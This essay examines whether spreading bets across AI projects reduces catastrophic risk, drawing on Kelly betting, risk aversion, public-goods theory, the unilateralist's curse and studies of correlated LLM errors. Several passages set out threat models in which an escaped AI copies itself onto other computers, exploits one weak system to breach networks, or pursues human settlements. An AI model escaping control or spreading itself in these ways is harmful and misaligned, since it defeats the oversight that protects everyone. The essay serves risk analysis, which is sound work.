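The plant that sprouts all its seeds has by far the highest average, with about a million expected descendants per original seed after 20 years. But that whole average comes from a one-in-a-million chance of 20 good years in a row, which would leave over a trillion seeds, and in every other case the plant dies out. The plant that sprouts a third of its seeds doubles its seed count in a good year and keeps two thirds of it in a bad one, and no other fixed share gives faster growth in the long run.

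Kelly betting, named after the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly, applies the same arithmetic to money. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything each time has the highest expected value, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten rounds. For this bet, the Kelly rule is to stake 20% of the gambler's current money each time, which maximizes its long-run growth rate.

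Both results arise because gains and losses multiply from one round to the next, so a single total loss wipes out everything gained before it. Correlation matters here too, because dormancy is a hedge against a common-cause failure, a bad year that kills all the seedlings together. If each seed had its own weather, about half the seedlings would survive every year, and a large population that sprouted every seed would double annually.

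Now suppose the world will end after one more season and every seed counts the same. Sprouting everything leaves an average of two seeds for each one you started with, and sprouting a third leaves 1.33. The survivors have no later season in which to multiply, so the argument from growth rates no longer applies. Someone might still prefer the smaller, safer harvest if they think the first surviving seed matters more than the second, but that is the same question about value that came up with quantum branches, and it doesn't depend on repetition.

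AI development might be a series of bets, since labs release new generations of models every few months. If each generation had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving ten generations would be about 60%. At 2% per generation, it would be about 82%. This is a strong reason to lower the risk of every generation, and it doesn't justify accepting a higher risk in any of them for the sake of variety. The plant's hedge works because dormant seeds are protected from the drought that kills the seedlings. For a civilization to hedge in the same way, some part of it would have to be protected from a failed AI project.

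The Kelly argument does apply to resources that compound. A foundation that hopes to fund safety research for 30 years should avoid staking its whole endowment on one investment, however good the odds, because a bankrupt foundation can't fund anything later.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Maximizing an average may be the wrong way to make one-off decisions. Several philosophers think that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Buchak's version, called risk-weighted expected utility, we start with the worst outcome, work upward, and multiply each improvement on the level below by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance counts for 0.64 of its size, and one with a 40% chance counts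 for 0.16.

We can apply this to A and B, assuming half the human future depends on each when effort is split. With r(p) = p², backing A alone is worth 0.60² = 0.36. If the strategies are independent, a split has an 80% chance of saving at least half the future and a 30% chance of saving all of it, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.80² + 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.365.

| Correlation between A and B | A alone | Equal split |
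|---|---|---|
| About −0.8 | 0.36 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.365 |
| About 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.305 |

This is quite a strong aversion to risk, but it only just makes up for B being worse when the strategies are independent, and it falls short when they are positively correlated. Buchak similarly finds that a risk-avoidant donor has more reason to spread money across charities the less the charities' successes overlap.

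If everyone shares one fate, the future is either lost or saved, with a value of 0 or 1. A risk-averse person then values a strategy with probability p of being safe at r(p). Since r increases with p, that person ranks all strategies in the same order as someone maximizing expected value. Appealing to risk aversion therefore doesn't answer the objection about variance in the case where the objection is strongest.

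Buchak also considers ambiguity, where people can't settle on a single probability. Suppose one group of experts gives A a 70% chance of success and B a 30% chance, and another group says the opposite. A cautious person who judges each option by its worst credible estimate would value either strategy alone at 30%. If we again assume that half the future depends on each strategy, they would value an equal split at 50%, because both groups give one half a 70% chance and the other a 30% chance. If the disagreement is instead between optimists who give both strategies 70% and pessimists who give both 30%, the worst estimate for a split is still 30%. Ambiguity therefore favors hedging only when the group that is more pessimistic about one strategy is more optimistic about the other.

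### Risk aversion and extinction

When there are more than two possible outcomes, risk aversion can change how options rank. Buchak compares three programs that add equal expected value: one makes a terrible event less likely, one does a small amount of good for certain, and one makes a wonderful event more likely. A risk-avoidant donor ranks them in that order. This ranking supports preventing extinction only if extinction is the terrible event.

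Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a long, miserable future would be worse than extinction. In his model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion happy years and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion miserable ones, and the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. There is a 1% chance of extinction within a century, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which makes it slightly more likely by working toward a painless end for humanity.

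Someone maximizing expected value should choose the Happy Future Fund, since avoiding extinction is a hundred times more likely to lead to a happy future than to a miserable one. Pettigrew then gives the donor a moderate aversion to risk, with r(p) = p^1.5. This donor would accept about 35 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. The happy future now gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, so the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much despite being a hundred times less likely. As a result, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last.

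Pettigrew also argues that this conclusion may bind people who don't mind risk. He describes a climber leading seven companions who are roped to her. She must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, and if she falls they will all be badly hurt. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who impose a risk of harm on others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. The same reasoning may apply to decisions about extinction, because they affect everyone and most people are risk-averse.

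He doesn't recommend donating to the Quiet End Foundation. On what to conclude, he writes "I confess, I don't know", and he expects many readers to decide that one of the premises must be false. The result is also sensitive to some of the numbers. If art, science and the like made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the donor would switch to the Happy Future Fund, but a slightly more cautious donor, with r(p) = p^1.6, wouldn't switch even if it were eight times as good.

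The argument's conclusion depends at least as much on the choice of charities. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000, and it does so by making every long future less likely. On Pettigrew's assumptions, a charity that worked directly against miserable futures, for instance by making permanent tyranny harder, would be better if it achieved the same reduction without making the happy future less likely. The argument does show that a risk-averse person can't treat all existential catastrophes alike. They might prefer a strategy that is somewhat more likely to fail if its failure would kill everyone and the other strategy's failure would leave everyone in lasting misery.

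### A donor's risk and the world's risk

Much of the everyday appeal of spreading bets may come from aversion to making no difference oneself, which *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes from aversion to bad outcomes in the world. In the paper's example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and thinks that each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If he splits the money instead of giving it all to one, the chance that he achieves nothing might fall from 50% to 25%. But $1,000 hardly changes the range of things that could happen to the world, so Mustafa is mostly reducing the risk that his own donation is wasted.

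The two kinds of caution can conflict. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

In one example, the world will have 10 units of value if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, unless a donor adds more. Option A always adds 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. A gives the world an equal chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an equal chance of 10 or 20 + x, so B is better for the world for any x above zero. But a donor who is averse to making no difference will choose A if x is small. For example, a donor who values the difference they make at its square root will choose A unless x is more than 20. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent. *Better difference-making views* proposes several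 repairs, such as no longer comparing each option with doing nothing.

The problem gets worse when several donors behave this way. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so exactly one of them will work. If both donors choose the safe project to avoid the risk of achieving nothing, together they save four lives and do some harm. They would have been certain to save four lives without doing any harm if both had taken the risk.

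A civilization can therefore be well diversified even if none of its funders are, so long as they make different bets. Buchak similarly concludes that a risk-avoidant donor choosing between two charities should give everything to one if the donor has good reason to believe that everyone else is giving to the other. By that reasoning, a funder with $1 million who wants the world to hedge against the failure of the dominant way of training AI should give none of the money to that approach, which already gets billions.

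## When one success is enough and when one failure is too many

Whether funding a neglected way of building AI makes everyone safer depends on how its results combine with those of other projects. Economists have studied this question for public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone in a group, including people who did nothing to provide them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider whether it helps to think of AI safety this way.

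Economists usually measure a public good by adding up everyone's contributions, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or the largest contribution matters. He imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, as Brooks recounts in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so flood protection there is a weakest-link good. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because everyone can use it even if only one of ten teams succeeds in developing it.

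People have different reasons to contribute in the two cases. An inhabitant of Anarchia can't rely on a neighbor's dyke but has no reason to build a higher one. A vaccine team can do less and hope another team succeeds. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. If one safe AI project can protect everyone, labs may leave the hard safety research to each other. If one failure can ruin everyone, a cautious lab may see little point in being much more careful than the most careless one. This is one of several ways rivalry can change a project's own chance of failing.

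### Three projects with the same odds

If the projects fail independently, and f₁, f₂ and so on are their chances of failing, then:

chance that all fail = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

The risk of catastrophe is the chance that every project fails if one success is enough, or the chance that at least one fails if one failure is too many. Suppose there are three projects, each with a 20% chance of failing.

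| How the failures are related | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 10% chance of a shared fault, otherwise independent | 10.1% | 36.8% |
| Perfectly correlated | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, a common cause has a 10% chance of ruining all three projects. If it doesn't, each project has an 11.1% chance of failing for its own reasons, so its total chance of failure is still 20%. The average number of failures is 0.6 in every row. As with strategies A and B, lower correlation makes the world safer when one success is enough and more dangerous when one failure is too many.

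Three perfectly correlated projects have the same risk as one. In the one-failure case, three projects can never be safer than any one of them alone, because whatever makes that one fail is already enough for a catastrophe. In the one-success case they can never be more dangerous. (Both statements assume that adding projects doesn't make the existing ones worse.)

People who don't know which case they are in can weigh the two by probability. If failures are independent, three projects are safer than one only if the probability of the one-success case is above 60%. With the 10% shared fault, it has to be above 63%. Somebody who thinks the two cases are equally likely should prefer a single project, or three identical ones, because diversification lowers the risk by 19.2 percentage points in the one-success case (from 20% to 0.8%) but raises it by 28.8 points in the other (from 20% to 48.8%).

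### Which case advanced AI resembles

The main reason to think that one failure could be too many is that software spreads easily. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could copy itself onto computers in other countries and threaten people who had never used it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world, and concludes that even competitors have an interest in sharing some safety information. Leaving Earth might not help. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind once told Elon Musk that AI could follow people into space.

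An attacker may also need to succeed only once. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyzes a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their best one. A hostile AI trying to break into the world's computer networks would have a similar advantage if one unprotected system gave it access to the rest.

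On the other side, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that doesn't share their goals. That would require some way for people to protect themselves from a project that had already failed. Brooks raises the same possibility about Anarchia. Suppose the island is a square and two inhabitants own half each. A nervous owner could build a dyke along the border with the neighbor as well as along the coast. This would take three lengths of dyke instead of two, each as long as one side of the island, but the island would no longer be a weakest link, because the neighbor's carelessness couldn't flood the owner's half. If the neighbor then protected the other coast, the two would have built five lengths, when four would have been enough if they had cooperated.

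For AI, the inner wall might be secure networks, defenses against engineered diseases, and trustworthy AI systems that could outmatch a hostile one. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* doubts that the trustworthy systems would be available, arguing that the most powerful AGI could copy itself until it filled most of the world's computers, and that if alignment failed, different AGIs would fail for the same reason. Another comment describes the pessimistic view as a claim that the ratio of defense to offense is infinite, which its writer sees no reason to believe.

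If the ratio is finite, its size matters. Suppose the three projects are equally powerful, the failed ones join forces, and the safe ones do too.

| How strong defense is | Independent | 10% shared fault | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe project can contain two failed ones | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Two safe projects can contain one failed one, but one can't contain two | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
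| Even two safe projects can't contain one failed one | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

Diversification lowers the risk in this example as long as defenders need no more than twice the attacker's resources. So the argument for several projects requires power to be fairly evenly spread, but doesn't require a single safe project to rescue everyone. If one lab controls most of the computing power, the outcome depends mainly on whether that lab's system is safe. A failure at a lab well behind the leaders should be easier to contain, because the defenders would have better systems than the attacker.

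The argument that one success is enough usually assumes that a safe system arrives first. That system could find and repair security flaws before a hostile AI exploited them, and help governments detect dangerous projects. It would have to provide this kind of protection, because a harmless system that only answers questions could still leave everyone exposed to another lab's mistake.

Running three projects instead of one can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether a protective system can defeat a dangerous one that arrived first. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of producing a system that protects everyone, a 40% chance of producing one that is merely harmless, and a 20% chance of producing a dangerous one. A single project then carries a 20% risk. With three independent projects, if a protective system can defeat a dangerous one at any time, catastrophe requires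 at least one dangerous system and no protective one, which has a probability of 0.6³ − 0.4³ = 15.2%. If instead the first protective or dangerous system to arrive prevails permanently, and each project is equally likely to finish first, the risk is (1 − 0.4³) × ⅓ = 31.2%. In that case, the risk is higher still if careless projects tend to finish sooner.

So a good case for running several AGI projects needs an explanation of how people would contain the first failure. Without one, it seems safer to assume that one failure is too many for the most capable systems.

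### Joining in because someone else will start

Shared faults can also affect whether anyone starts a dangerous project. Conitzer considers two parties who can each start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which then designs a better one still. A party gains 1 by starting, and each process causes expected damage of r to both parties.

If the damage adds up and r is ¾, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains ¼ by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with −½ instead of the 0 they would have had if both held back. If r is 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other party does.

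But the risks might not add together. Perhaps such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no further risk. If r is ¾, both parties now gain from starting, and the dilemma disappears. If r is 3/2, neither should start if the other holds back, but a party that expects the other to start gains by starting too.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. A tenant living there alone would never light a candle, because the risk of losing everything is too great. But if the neighbor already burns candles every evening, one more makes no difference. Conitzer thinks the tenants would most likely have formed the habit by safely lighting tiny candles for years before the shops switched to huge ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

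When one failure is too many, correlation therefore makes a second project less dangerous but also weakens each party's reason to hold back. With r at 3/2, a party gains by joining in if the second project adds less than two thirds as much expected damage as the first. At the earlier 20% odds, a second independent project raises the chance of at least one failure from 20% to 36%, adding four fifths as much risk as the first. With the 10% shared fault, the chance rises only to 28.9%, so the second project adds less than half as much risk as the first. A party that would always hold back if the risks were independent might go ahead if they were partly shared, only because it expected its rival to.

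Conitzer thinks the risks from each party's pursuit of recursive self-improvement probably add up only partly, and that the parties should be able to agree on the safer course. When the risks are largely shared, a credible promise to hold back is especially valuable, because each party wants to hold back if the other does.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every lab cares only about the common good, one may start a project that nearly everyone else considers too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

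Suppose several labs are deciding whether to release a powerful system, and any one of them can do it alone. The release would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates this value, and its estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A lab goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, so it has to overestimate the value by more than 1. The chance of that, p, is about 16%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N labs goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

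| Labs able to act | Chance that at least one releases the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

The formula for the one-failure case also applies here, except that the failure is now an error of judgment. No lab is selfish or biased toward release, but the most optimistic one makes the decision, and the highest of ten estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of two. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a landowner, expected little harm from a few rabbits and imported them in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

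If all the labs relied on the same flawed study, their errors would be correlated and the risk would stay close to 16% however many labs there were. Differences of opinion among labs raise the risk when any one of them can release the system, but lower it when they decide by vote. If five labs with independent errors release the system only when at least three favor it, the chance of a mistaken release is 3%, compared with 58% if each can act alone.

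Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way is to share evidence and arguments before anyone decides. That may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

Each lab can also correct for the curse without talking to the others, by asking what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, since that is when its decision matters most. If the true values of possible initiatives cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two labs should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of a mistaken release by any of four labs from 50% to about 9%. If the release were beneficial,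 with a value of +1, there would still be a 94% chance of it happening, because only one of the four labs has to go ahead.

Real organizations rarely have such neat numbers, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest rules that let people disagree in private but not act on it, or in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought." Labs could hold a majority vote, imagine how a vote would go, or defer to existing laws and customs. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias toward acting, but few people would accept that rule. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

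A vote limited to labs capable of building AGI would lean toward optimists, because an organization that had decided years ago that AGI was too dangerous wouldn't have developed the ability to build it. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem, and also that the people affected may have a right to be consulted. National laws may not solve the problem either, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

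The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. A treaty that every country must ratify can fail because a single government underestimates its value. A pause in AI development that needed every lab's consent could fail for the same reason.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view of acting alone, and it has some historical support. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the public might belong in the imagined vote. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

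The objection is stronger for leaks and inventions than for AGI. A society can benefit from a hundred acts of defiance even if ten go badly, provided it survives those ten. If one failed AGI project were enough to ruin everyone, the successes could not make up for it.

### Making risks separate

Another way to deal with bad projects is to limit how far their effects can spread, an approach Newberry describes in *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*. It doesn't change the chance of a disaster in any one place, but aims to prevent disasters from striking everywhere at once. Some butterflies live in small groups in separate meadows. A storm or plant disease can wipe out a group, but occasionally a butterfly from another meadow is blown in and starts a new one. The species survives as long as butterflies resettle meadows faster than they lose them.

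Resettlement makes a big difference. Suppose two human settlements each have an independent 10% chance of collapsing in any century. If nobody can rebuild a lost settlement, the chance that at least one is still there after ten centuries is 58%. If the survivors always rebuild the lost settlement before the next century begins, the chance is 90%.

Newberry recommends starting with a particular danger and asking how to separate people from it. A city meant to survive pandemics might restrict travel and imports and earn its income from software. One meant to survive the darkened skies after a nuclear war would need food that grows without sunlight, and good enough relations with other countries to avoid being a target. Ideally, the separation should also keep a disaster inside the city from spreading to everyone else.

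Newberry expects modularity to help at least somewhat against asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but not much against unaligned AI, which could pursue the survivors. Newberry considers sending a spacecraft away too fast to catch, but we can't predict how fast later spacecraft will be, and a laser beam would overtake it anyway. A craft might also be disguised as an asteroid. Anders Sandberg, a researcher Newberry consulted, thought this might be feasible for an unpowered craft but hard or impossible for an accelerating one. Even if the survivors escaped, they might never be able to return to resettle Earth.

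More settlements can also mean more places where a disaster could begin. In 2025 comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates risks such as asteroid impacts, for which other settlements serve as backups, from events in one settlement that destroy all the others. Backups don't help against the second kind, and if every settlement could cause such an event, each new one adds to the danger. In Ord's simple model, every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle lost planets unless every planet fails in the same century.

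With one planet, the risk of extinction is about 10% per century, and with two it is about 1%. The risk is lowest at about six planets, where there is roughly a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all separately and a six-in-a-million chance that one destroys the rest. After that, each extra planet adds more danger than protection. At a million planets, the risk is about 63% per century.

Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, and the best number of planets depends heavily on them. If each planet had a 1% chance per century of destroying everyone, two planets would be best, with a total risk of 3%. At 10%, one planet would be best. AI projects could follow the same pattern, because some of their failures would harm only the developer and its customers while others might harm everybody. A few projects could then be safer than one or many, but only if the failures that harm everybody are much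 rarer than the ones that don't.

In Ord's argument, the risk depends on how many separately governed places could cause a universal disaster. Ord suspects that doubling the population of a well-governed star system wouldn't double the risk, but that doubling the number of independent star systems might. Ord therefore suggests, among other things, ensuring that almost no settlement has dangerous abilities. For AI, this would mean that many organizations could study different safety methods, while very few, or none, could build an AI that could destroy everyone.

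We don't know how often a disaster in one settlement would reach the others. Lukas Finnveden, replying to the same post, thinks defense is probably easier than attack over interstellar distances, because an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy from very far away on a tiny target that can move unpredictably. Finnveden isn't very confident in this argument, but puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%.

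Some settlements might also protect themselves through isolation. A misaligned AI can't spread by radio to a world where nobody is listening, and people who left Earth for religious or moral reasons might be glad to cut off contact. Others might use their own advanced AI to keep messages out, or give up modern technology altogether. Only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. But an AI that could defeat everyone on Earth could probably also send weapons to the settlements, since weapons don't need air, food or a habitable planet. It would have a reason to do so if it wanted the settlements' raw materials. And isolation can work only for settlements that can support themselves without Earth, and those may not exist until long after the first AGI.

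## How alike the leading AI models are in their mistakes

Several labs are several independent bets only if their systems tend to fail in different situations. Nobody can measure this for AGI projects yet, because none has succeeded or failed. But software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, and researchers have measured how often today's AI models make the same mistakes.

Engineers wanted to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

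In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

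Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes turned up at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI, each lab's testing makes its own system safer but the remaining failures more alike across labs.

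In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that some supporters of N-version programming had criticized the experiment inaccurately. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but most of the faulty ones found the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form a flat triangle.

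Using a different company's coding tool made little difference. When two programs from the same tool both had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time, compared with 55% for programs from different tools.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged 173 each, so most of the benefit came from outvoting that program. Voting couldn't fix the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it, and the worst trios failed 419 times.

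### How sensible choices produce a monoculture

A monoculture can arise even if nobody wants one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. A shared scoring algorithm can look like the best choice to each organization that uses it, yet the organizations' correlated mistakes can leave society worse off than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgment.

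Suppose two firms are hiring from the same three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. An algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time, and each firm's own interviewers do so 70% of the time. When either method gets this wrong, it is equally likely to put that applicant second or third. A coin toss decides which firm picks first, and the other firm takes the highest remaining name on its list. These are a firm's chances of hiring the outstanding applicant:

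| | Other firm uses its interviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own interviewers | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| Algorithm | 52.8% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 45% chance, compared with 46.6% if both had kept their interviewers. When the first firm overlooks the outstanding applicant, a second firm with its own interviewers judges the applicants afresh, while a second firm with the same algorithm only takes the next name on the same flawed ranking.

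AI labs could end up in the same position. If one training method or safety test is slightly better than the rest, every lab has a good reason to adopt it, and the world then concentrates on one strategy without any government or funder deciding that it should. Whether this is bad depends on how the labs' results combine. In the hiring example, variety helps because the second firm can make up for the first firm's mistake.

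### Different companies, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of models within each of two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349, using their answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

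Two people who both missed a question would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some of the matches between models are harder to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

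More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. (On the larger leaderboard the two effects were closer, at 5 and 7 points.)

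If this pattern holds, the leading labs become less diverse as they improve. But flaws in the tests could account for part of it. When the official answer to a question is wrong, the most accurate models will tend to agree on the right one, and the scoring counts that as a shared mistake. The pattern may also not hold for computer code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores how much the failures of AI-written programs overlap, with 0 meaning no more than chance. The average was 2.04, so failures were clearly correlated, but stronger models failed in more distinct ways than weaker ones. The least similar pair of models scored 0.80, and a pair of weak models scored 2.40. The two results may differ because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can fail in thousands of ways.

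### What ten models are worth

Errors are most strongly correlated between copies of the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model imaginary money to bet on which of two statements was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for the effective number of bets, the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no difference. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

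Models from different developers were less alike, with an average correlation of 0.40. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation among ten copies of a single model almost to that level, from 0.60 to 0.44, by giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine larger models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human readers had given. Kohli estimated that the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and that ten human readers would be worth 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine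 was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

Two other studies compare models from the same developer with models from different ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on an easier and a harder set of questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 models whose internals are open to inspection and trained simple detectors to identify whether a model treats a claim as true, based on its internal activity.

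| Study | Correlation, same developer | Correlation, different developers | Independent models that ten from different developers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 (copies of one model) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, internal detectors | 0.36 | 0.26 | 3.0 |

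Mistakes are somewhat less correlated between models from different labs than between models from the same lab, but the difference is small compared with either correlation. In Kohli's study, the three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar.

A reduction of this size prevents few joint errors. If two models have error rates of e₁ and e₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

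chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. They are both wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, 8.2% if the correlation between their errors is 0.26, and 9.8% if it is 0.36. Cutting each model's error rate to 17% while the correlation stays at 0.36 would help slightly more than lowering the correlation to 0.26, since both models would then be wrong 8.0% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found roughly what this calculation predicts. With one type of detector, both models' detectors accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when the models came from the same developer and 8.9% when they came from different developers. With another type, pairs from different developers did slightly worse than pairs from the same developer.

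Forecasting errors look even more correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

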